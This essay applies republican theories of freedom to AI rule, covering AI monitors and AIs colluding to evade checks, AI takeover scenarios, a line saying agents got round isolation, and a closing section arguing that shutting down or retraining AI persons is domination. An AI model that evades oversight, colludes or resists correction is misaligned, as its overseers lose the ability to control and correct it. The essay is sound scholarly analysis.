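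Pettit's *tough-luck test* is meant to show when a person is still free even though a democratic decision has gone against her. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind a woman's house. She may be furious, but the system passes the test if she has good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck and didn't depend on officials' hostility or indifference to her. The system can pass even if a spiteful official had a hand in the decision, provided that it would have put the prison there anyway when working properly. She doesn't have to believe that it was tough luck, and she can keep campaigning against the prison.

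If a despot took a woman's land for a project, she would have reason to wonder whether he chose it out of spite, perhaps because her brother once insulted a minister. An AI ruler might publish its figures for four hundred possible sites and show that hers was the cheapest by a wide margin. She might then have stronger grounds for ruling out spite than most citizens of democracies ever get.

This wouldn't make her free, because Pettit intends the test for systems that the citizens already control in roughly equal shares. She would also be relying on the AI's own figures. When a town council chooses a site, she can read the minutes, hire a surveyor and work out for herself whether the decision makes sense. She might not be able to do any of that with a plan based on ten thousand factors.

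### When people can't follow the ruler's reasons

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this difficulty affects almost everything political theorists have said about restraining power. Their remedies assume *cognitive comparability*, meaning that rulers and the people they rule think in roughly similar ways. To contest a decision, for instance, a citizen has to be able to tell when it is arbitrary. Theorists have rarely stated this assumption because it has always been true of human rulers.

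To test the assumption, Rost asks whether a superintelligence could hold even a limited office. The AI would have a single task, such as monitoring a treaty, and would at least try to do it. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the office, and its mandate would expire unless they renewed it. Rost then checks this arrangement against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limited scope, and the wider system's ability to survive if the arrangement fails.

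The arrangement fails four of the six for reasons Rost thinks are built into it. Better design might fix two of them. Several AIs could rule instead of one, so that a single breakdown wouldn't be a catastrophe, and courts could enforce the limits of the office. Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination are deeper. Nobody has yet explained how a ruler can justify itself to people who couldn't follow its reasoning, or what it would mean for them to control it.

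Limits on the office would be under constant pressure because the superintelligence would be good at its work. A legislature that saw how well the superintelligence monitored one treaty might put it in charge of another, then the ports, then the hospitals during an epidemic. Each step could be democratic, and after thirty years the legislature might have little left to do. Despots have often gained emergency powers in a similar way, but few have had those powers extended because they performed well.

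Rost's point about checks failing together is more original. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, judge whether inflation is on target, and appoint someone else. A weakness in one check needn't weaken the others. Legislators overseeing a superintelligence might be unable to follow its reasoning, tell a good answer from a clever evasion, or know whether a penalty would have any effect. All of these checks depend on the legislators' ability to judge for themselves, so losing that ability would mean losing all the checks at once.

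Secrecy alone doesn't have this effect. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but required warnings about its limits. The program's maker kept its workings secret but could have revealed them, and a statistician could have understood them. Rost calls this *opacity* and distinguishes it from *incomprehensibility*, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even if they could see all of it. Rost acknowledges that part of the argument would no longer hold if better tools for inspecting AI systems made a superintelligence's reasoning intelligible.

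One objection is that the argument is circular. Rost takes the six requirements mostly from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers, and then applies them to a ruler that citizens by definition can't understand, so the ruler is bound to fail. Rost replies that not every institution fails the test, since existing ones get mixed results. Central banks, for example, largely pass on accountability, while the sentencing program partly fails on legitimacy.

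That answer doesn't quite meet the objection. People can understand all the existing institutions, so mixed results among them don't rule out that the result for a superintelligence was fixed in advance. Rost does better in the other answer, admitting the commitments openly and asking whether each failure is the fault of the superintelligence or of the theory. On this reading, the paper shows that the usual accounts of control don't explain how people could control a superintelligence, not that people never could.

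A better republican reply may be that control needs less understanding than Rost supposes. Voters throw out governments over the price of bread without understanding monetary policy. If people could reliably dismiss an AI ruler, they could do so because they were hungry, without following its reasoning. Rost doubts that they could judge it even by results, because a superintelligence could influence the measures people used and they could hardly tell how things would have gone without it. That worry is serious for subtle harms, such as the planning regulation aimed at forty-one households, but much less so for hunger.

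Whether the dismissal would take effect depends on power. A brilliant prisoner is still a prisoner if the walls hold, though he might persuade the guards to let him out. Similarly, a superintelligence's understanding is dangerous mostly because it could find a way around its constraints. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution or replacing an official, but Rost notes that there is nothing to reform or replace when the domination comes from the gap in ability.

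A human despot's subjects can't stop him, but they understand what he is doing. When he jails an editor, everybody knows why. People under an AI civilization might be unable to stop it and also unable to tell what it was doing to them.

### Setting AIs to watch AIs

If people can't follow what an AI is doing, perhaps another AI can. It could read the planning regulation, notice the forty-one households and alert people. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need several AIs that check one another. But an AI powerful enough to restrain the ruler might also be able to rule.

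Simpson thinks that every check on power faces this difficulty. Imagine a slave with three masters. Any two of them could overpower him together, but none could do it alone. One master wants to attack him and the other two are kind. The slave depends on the goodwill of each kind master, because if either changed sides, the attack would go ahead. Suppose instead that all three are kind. Simpson says the slave is still dominated, because he still has reason to keep them happy and only their goodwill stops them from attacking.

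Simpson mainly criticises the claim that the people can restrain their government. No citizen could stage a revolution alone, so they must hold this power together. Simpson tests for such a power by asking whether a group would succeed if all its members wanted to do something by acting together and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. By this test the people can resist their government, but any large enough group of neighbours can also attack any individual, so Simpson thinks nobody can have republican freedom.

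Lovett and Pettit reply that the test leaves out what people need in order to combine. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and two men who live nearby would each like to attack her but couldn't manage it alone. Even if each would join the other, they can't attack her together unless they know of each other's wish and have a place to meet. Finding out is risky, because a man who suggests a mugging to his neighbour is likely to be reported to the police. Lovett and Pettit call the two men a merely *potential* team. A *capable* team already has shared awareness and a strategy, and lacks at most the desire to act.

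Lovett and Pettit argue that in a healthy democracy, the people are a team capable of resisting a government that breaks the constitution. Citizens remember earlier protests, civic groups keep watch, and anyone who speaks out can expect support. The same habits make it harder to gang up on an individual, because others would condemn anyone who tried to organise it. They admit that this doesn't describe every democracy. Where the authorities intimidate people, or where people have stopped caring about politics, there may be no team capable of resisting.

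The reply works well for millions of strangers, but much less well for a few AIs. Suppose three AIs each run a third of a country's police and power supply, and any two could overpower the third and everyone else. On this reply, any two are only a potential team, and people have no common master, until the two are ready to combine. But AIs in open contact could presumably agree on a plan in seconds.

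Lovett and Pettit foresee something like this when they say that, with only three masters, it might be very easy for two to form a team, and the slave may well have reason to fear them. They still count this as only a danger of future domination. The distinction between present domination and the danger of it is sound, but it matters less as the time needed to combine gets shorter. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict. The three AIs illustrate this vagueness, because republicans haven't said how hard it must be for the powerful to combine before the weak count as protected.

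Simpson concludes instead that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, whatever the institutions. On that view, relying on a friendly AI's good character may be no worse in kind than relying on one's neighbours, but the numbers differ. Someone who relies on her neighbours needs thousands of people not to turn against her all at once, while someone who relies on three AIs needs only two of them to stay kind. Simpson would resist the idea that large numbers make the danger slight. He wrote the paper in Ahmedabad, an Indian city affected by anti-Muslim riots, and he thinks people in stable countries forget how easily a crowd can form.

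History gives some idea of how the weak fare among rival powers. In the nineteenth century Siam lost territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to a shared border. Poland also lay between rival powers, and the Poles couldn't control whether those powers quarrelled or agreed. Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide Poland, and by 1795 they had taken all of its territory.

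Humans might have more to bargain with than the Poles did. Bales suggests that if no single AI could defeat all the others, people might ally with some AIs against the rest, and that even fairly weak AIs under human control could narrow the gap in power. Some AIs might also care about human welfare and build safeguards against those that didn't. But Bales also cites research finding that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade with each other, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely, since each country can then do without one of them. A lone AI that traded with humans might therefore have more reason to keep the peace than one of several AIs that could trade among themselves.

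None of this gives people control. A despot may keep two secret police forces that spy on each other. This makes him safer from a coup, but it leaves his subjects with two sets of informers to worry about. AIs that check one another free people only if the checking serves the people and they can keep it that way. Otherwise, an AI that defeats the ruler on their behalf becomes the new ruler, and they have to hope that it is a better one.

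One way to avoid this is to give the watchers a power to block but no power to act. Simpson mentions a nuclear strike that requires a president, a defence minister and a chief of staff to turn their keys at the same time. Suppose that AIs could use force against people only if three keys were turned together, and that an elected human assembly held one of the keys. Even if the AIs all agreed to use force, they couldn't do so without the assembly. The assembly wouldn't have to be cleverer than the AIs, but it would have to keep refusing when they tried to persuade it.

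Simpson remarks in passing that "perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection". Such machines would end the regress in which every guard needs another guard, because a thing without a will can't be anybody's master. A mechanical lock has no will, but it would have to withstand an AI far cleverer than the lock's builders. An AI guard might be better at keeping other AIs out, but it would have a will of its own.

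### Keeping the gap small

All these checks would work better if the AIs were less far ahead of people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the leading AI companies to agree on these limits and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

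Their reason is close to Rost's. Even a perfectly aligned AI, they write, might be beyond people's control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". This is close to Sparrow's view of friendly AI. Their proposal is republican in spirit because they want to restrict the power of AI systems as well as make them kind.

It requires a way to measure how capable an AI is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI's behaviour. That amounts to a promise to preserve something like cognitive comparability, at least between the AI and the company's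 own researchers.

Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomes the proposal but thinks loss is a poor limit by itself. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable, and the limit would encourage it to do so.

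Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how large this loophole is, using open weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity (another way of expressing loss), scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the most advanced private models behaved similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure of, freezing perplexity would only halve the speed of progress. The gap between AIs and people would still grow, but more slowly, which would give people more time to prepare.

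A better measure would not settle who enforces the limit. If the companies only promise one another to respect it, everyone else depends on them to keep that promise, much as the despot's subjects depend on him to keep his. Republicans would want legislatures to set the limits and courts to enforce them. They would also worry about the provision for loosening the limits. Each relaxation might look reasonable, especially if the last one had gone well, and the limits could disappear as gradually as the powers of Rost's legislature did.

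A limit on how intelligent each AI can be does not restrict how many there are. A hundred million AIs, each no more intelligent than a good civil servant, could run a country together, and if they could all rely on one another, people might find them as hard to remove as a single superintelligence. People could at least understand what such AIs were doing, and could hope to detect any wrongdoing.

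Limits on AI capability protect people least from a human despot with AI enforcers. His drones and AI clerks need only be about as capable as the people they replace, so any limit AI companies are likely to agree on would still allow him to use all of them. To protect people from him, a country would have to make sure in advance that nobody could command all its machines alone.

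## How should freedom from domination be weighed against welfare and survival?

A country that refuses to build machines nobody can check may give up better medicine, longer lives and protection from its neighbours. Whether refusing is worth it depends on how much freedom from domination matters compared with those other things, and on how much domination the country would avoid.

### More and less domination

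In his 1997 book, Pettit wrote that non-domination comes in degrees "both of intensity and extent" (quoted in Luck). Intensity concerns how easily the powerful can interfere and how much harm they can do. A landlord who can change the locks tonight dominates his tenant more intensely than one who would first have to persuade a judge. Extent concerns how much of someone's life the power covers. A mining company that owns the miner's house, the only shop and the school has power over far more of his choices than a landlord does. The number of people under the power also matters when whole populations are at stake.

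Domination can be high in intensity but low in extent, or the reverse. One ruler might be able to do anything he likes to people who practise a certain religion, but have no other powers. Another might be able to impose only a small fine, but for any act. Republicans have no agreed way to weigh intensity against extent, so they may be unable to say which ruler is worse. An unrestrained AI civilization is easier to rank because its domination would probably be both the most intense and the most extensive.

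### A goal or a constraint

Someone who cares about non-domination could treat it as a goal and try to bring about as much of it as possible, or treat it as a constraint that forbids dominating anyone, whatever the results.

Pettit treats non-domination as a goal for the state to promote. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, calls his view a "freedom-centred consequentialism", meaning that Pettit judges a state by how much freedom it produces. McBride reports that Pettit regards non-domination as a primary good, something people have reason to want whatever else they want. A monk and a stockbroker disagree about how to live, but neither can follow his plans securely if somebody else can cancel them. So a state can promote non-domination without telling anyone what a good life is. Pettit also thinks people can't produce this good alone. A worker is safe from her employer only if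 many other people uphold laws and customs that protect her. A state that merely avoided dominating her itself would leave her employer's power as it was.

A defender of constraints can accept nearly all of this, since a duty not to dominate people is compatible with a further duty to protect them. The two views conflict only when someone could reduce domination overall by dominating somebody. Suppose a friendly AI offers to depose every despot on Earth, provided nobody can ever remove it. The despots' subjects would exchange one master for another, while the citizens of democracies would acquire a master they didn't have before. Someone whose goal is to reduce domination would have to compare the sizes of the two groups and consider how severely the despots dominate their subjects, while someone who accepts the constraint can refuse the offer without making that comparison.

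Pettit softens the goal somewhat in his 2026 paper. He wants each citizen to have an adequate degree of security, equal to everyone else's, and he quotes Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". This standard rules out enslaving one person to make a thousand comfortable people slightly more secure. It gives less guidance when someone will fall short of adequate security whatever the state does. McBride suggests that non-domination might fit better into an egalitarian theory of justice if republicans separated it from consequentialism altogether.

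Neither view settles how non-domination ranks against other values. A republican might give it absolute priority or treat it as one important value among several.

### Four outcomes

Suppose that a ruler governs all of humanity and nobody can remove it. The ruler might be a cruel human tyrant, a benevolent human despot or a benevolent AI civilization, and the benevolent ones stay benevolent for as long as anyone now alive. The fourth outcome is that an asteroid kills everybody. (An asteroid keeps the comparison from also being about murder.)

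| Standard | Cruel human tyrant | Benevolent human despot | Benevolent AI civilization | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-domination alone | Severe domination | Severe domination | Severe domination, perhaps the worst | No domination, but nobody is free |
| Expected interference | Very high | Low | Very low | None |
| Subordination | Severe | Real but milder | None, if only natural persons can be superiors | None |
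| Collective self-determination | None | None | None | None, and no chance of regaining it |
| Welfare | Very low | Fairly good | Possibly very high | None |

The tyrant and the despot rank equally on non-domination alone, because they could do the same things to the same people. The AI civilization may rank slightly lower because it wouldn't need soldiers or clerks, who might refuse to carry out orders. Extinction would leave nobody to be either dominated or free.

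Republicans needn't use this standard alone, which would absurdly give them no reason to prefer the kind despot to the cruel tyrant. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but he also wrote a lot about the whippings. Pettit accepts that choosing without interference is an ideal in its own right, and says it can help to compare two regimes that do equally well or badly by republican standards, as the tyrant and the despot do.

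The tyrant interferes constantly, with arrests, confiscations and threats. The despot seldom does, though a bad mood or a bad heir could change that. The AI civilization hardly interferes at all, assuming it stays kind, but anyone who doubts that assumption would expect more interference. The asteroid doesn't interfere with anyone in the republican sense, because it isn't an agent. Counting only interference therefore makes extinction look much better than it is. The dead have no options, so extinction would rank last if freedom were measured by counting open options.

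Under the tyrant, people suffer subordination in every way Kolodny describes. He uses his power, enjoys having it, and sees his subjects cower. The despot's subjects still rank below him, however courteous he is, because they lack equal influence. If only natural persons can be superiors, nobody ranks below the AI civilization, though that conclusion is doubtful for an AI that closely resembles a person. Extinction ends subordination because nobody is left to rank.

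People don't govern themselves under any of the rulers, but they might one day recover self-government, even if the odds are poor. Extinction is final, so it removes that possibility.

The tyrant's subjects are poor and frightened. The despot's subjects live about as well as people in a decently run country today, and the AI civilization might cure diseases that no human government could. Extinction brings no happiness and no suffering, so on welfare alone it could rank above the tyrant's rule if most people's lives under him were worse than no life at all.

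### The empty world

The extinction column raises a puzzle for republicans. McBride describes Frank Lovett as arguing for "a conception of justice as the minimisation of domination". Taken literally and applied to whether people should exist, this conception favours a world without people, because nobody there could be dominated.

Suppose we score each person's domination from 0 for none to 10 for slavery. In a good republic of ten million people, everyone might score 1, because no legal system protects anyone perfectly, for a total of ten million. An empty country has a total of zero, so it does better than the best republic anyone could build. Using the average doesn't help much. If nine people score 0 and a slave scores 10, the average is 1, and it falls to 0 if the slave dies.

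By Gheaus's standard, even excellent parents dominate their children to some degree, so people could reduce domination by having no children. If everyone did this, domination would end within about a century because no people would be left, and nobody would have to die early. Gheaus avoids the conclusion that people should stop having children by giving more weight to children's need for care and intimacy. Lovett was presumably thinking about how to arrange an existing society, and he could reply that the goal is to minimise domination only among people who will be alive anyway.

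A simpler solution is to promote the enjoyment of freedom instead of minimising domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses language that fits both aims. It says republican freedom requires only "the absence of something", a condition an empty world meets, but it also defines freedom as the "robust enjoyment of non-domination", which requires someone to enjoy it. Pettit is clearer. He holds that people who lack the capacity to make a choice aren't candidates for freedom in it. The dead lack that capacity, so an empty world contains no freedom.

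If we score freedom as 10 minus domination, the republic of ten million has 90 million points of freedom and the empty country still has zero, so the republic is better. But if the subjects of an AI civilization all score 10 for domination, their freedom is also zero. Promoting freedom then favours neither extinction nor life under an absolute ruler. To prefer survival, a republican has to care about something else, such as people's welfare, or hope that the subjects or their descendants will become freer.

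Patrick Henry is supposed to have told his fellow Virginians in 1775, "Give me liberty, or give me death!" A person may make that choice for himself. But a government that made it for everyone would not be respecting the freedom of the millions of people who would rather live under a master than die.

A constraint against domination also doesn't support killing everyone to end domination. Suppose an AI could kill everyone painlessly in their sleep. An agent that aimed to minimise domination might think this worthwhile, since one night of absolute power would prevent all future domination. The constraint forbids it because the AI would be dominating its victims and taking away all their options.

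### What would put every human tyrant first

Some people may feel that even a terrible human ruler would be better than an AI one, because humanity would at least still be in human hands. The table doesn't support this. A benevolent AI civilization does about as badly as a cruel tyrant by non-domination and self-determination, and much better by interference and welfare. To rank every human tyranny above every form of AI rule, one needs a further premise:

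*Keeping power in human hands matters more than any difference in how the rulers treat people.*

The words "any difference" make this premise very strong. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years. Someone who accepts the premise must prefer a world run that way, for as long as anyone survived, to one in which an AI civilization left people alone and cured their illnesses.

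The premise doesn't follow from non-domination, because non-domination gives no special place to human rulers. Pettit quotes Kolodny as saying of the republican view that "there is no restriction on the sort of will that can dominate". Domination depends on whether the people under a power can check it, and the Cambodians couldn't check Pol Pot. The premise doesn't follow from collective self-determination either, since a people doesn't govern itself merely because its tyrant is one of them.

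A more moderate argument is that human tyrannies end and an AI civilization might not, so people who wanted freedom for their grandchildren could sensibly put up with a worse human ruler now. This is a good argument in many cases, and a republican can make it without caring whether the ruler is human. But it can't justify preferring every human tyranny to AI rule. Some tyrants might kill everyone before they died, and a tyrant with AI enforcers might found a regime as durable as an AI's.

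### If a human seized power instead

The table assumes that the AI civilization is benevolent, but we can't assume that about a ruler who takes power by force. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, drops the assumption in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He asks whether it would be worse for an AI to take over the world or for a human to do so with AI's help, and leans towards thinking the human would be worse.

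Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does, because humans and AIs acquire their characters differently. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers try to reward AIs only for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can watch an AI's behaviour, and even its reasoning, far more closely than any parent can watch a child.

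But people who try to take over the world are more likely than the average human to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and they may also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI might have strange aims, but Davidson thinks it is much less likely to want people to suffer for the sake of it.

An AI that seized power wouldn't be an average AI either, which counts somewhat against Davidson's conclusion. Its makers would have tried to prevent the takeover and failed, so they may have failed to give it good values too. We also know much less about the range of values AIs might have than about the human range. If the AI range is wider, AIs could have better values than humans on average, while the AIs that seize power have worse values than the humans who do. As an invented example, suppose the goodness of human values follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that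 of AI values follows one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only agents that score below −2 seize power, the humans among them score about −2.4 on average, and the AIs about −3.6.

Davidson thinks this kind of picture is too simple, because whether an agent seizes power depends less on its ultimate aims than on whether it respects laws and other people's freedom. Training could make an AI care about human welfare but fail to make it cooperative. However, a ruler who cares about people's welfare but not their freedom is the kindly master that republicans warn against.

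Davidson also worries that future AIs will learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done. Such an AI might want above all to make steady progress and waste no resources, and it could fill the future with activity that has no value to anyone. A human tyrant might even improve once secure, since someone who already owns everything has less reason to cheat and bully. Davidson's evidence for the good character of AIs is that the models of early 2025 were "really nice and ethical", but in 2026 agents got round OpenAI's attempts to isolate them, which is a reason to rely less on that evidence.

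In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, however, a reader wrote that they and various others had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation than an AI takeover. The reader recalled that the subject was a common one at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, and also pointed out the word "might" in the title.

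This argument is about what each ruler would do with its power, so it bears on the table's rows for interference and welfare, not on the republican objection to domination. But if Davidson might be right, people who would accept any human ruler to avoid an AI one are taking a risk they may not have noticed.

### If AIs are persons

The discussion so far has considered only the freedom of humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, republicans usually hold that only an agent that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires can dominate or be dominated. On this view, an AI with enough agency to dominate people also has enough to be dominated itself.

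It is less clear whether it would matter if an AI had a master. Pettit agrees with Kolodny that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons. On that view, nobody wrongs an AI by dominating it. But Pettit makes the point to set aside groups, which he thinks matter only through their members, and an AI isn't made up of human members. If an AI were a person with a life of its own that could go well or badly, it would seem natural to extend the account to it.

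Human control over such AIs would then be domination. A company that can retrain, copy or delete them whenever it likes has more power over them than any slave owner had over a slave, because no owner could rewrite what a slave wanted. The control would still be domination even if the company were considerate or had trained the AIs to welcome it.

The off switch that protects people from a master would make them masters themselves. They might still be justified in keeping it for as long as they couldn't tell what the AIs would do without it, just as other kinds of domination may be justified even though they take away someone's freedom. But the power to use the switch needn't be uncontrolled. A state can lock up a dangerous man without dominating him if the law treats him as it treats everyone else and he can challenge his detention before an independent court. People could likewise bind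 themselves to shut down an AI only for publicly stated reasons, with a hearing at which it could object.

The AIs would also need a list of basic liberties, different from the human one. It might include refusing a degrading task, but it could hardly include copying oneself at will, since Pettit requires that everyone be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, and there wouldn't be enough computers for all of them to do that.

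Copying AIs causes trouble for the goal of reducing domination, too. If 10 million humans lived with 990 million AI persons and one group had to rule the other, there would be far less domination if the AIs ruled, because fewer persons would be dominated. If there were only a million AIs, there would be less domination if the humans ruled. Whoever controlled the copying could therefore decide which group ought to rule. A constraint against domination avoids this result by forbidding either group to rule the other, though it doesn't explain how to stop them.

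AIs could also be free or unfree in relation to one another, and equal power wouldn't be enough to make them free. The encyclopedia describes an example from Andreas Schmidt in which two equally matched gunslingers meet in a place without laws. Schmidt says they dominate each other, since either could kill the other by drawing first. (MacRae disagrees, because he thinks domination requires unequal status.) On Schmidt's view, a million AIs that could delete one another would all be unfree. Laws and courts that protected each of them from the rest would make them freer.

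A community of AIs like that would have value by republican standards, even if it ruled over humans. It would be better, at least for the AIs, than a single superintelligence with a million servants that it could erase at will. But its value wouldn't excuse what it did to people, just as the freedom that citizens of the Roman republic prized didn't excuse their owning slaves.

If the freedom of AIs counts, a world without humans could still contain free beings. Someone who wanted only to promote as much freedom as possible might prefer a billion free AIs and no humans to ten million humans under a tyrant. So promoting freedom avoids the conclusion that nobody should exist, but it could still support replacing humans with AIs. Pettit's later standard helps more here because it requires equal security for each person. Under that standard, a woman whom the AIs had pushed aside to make room for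 themselves would still have a complaint, however many AIs were free.
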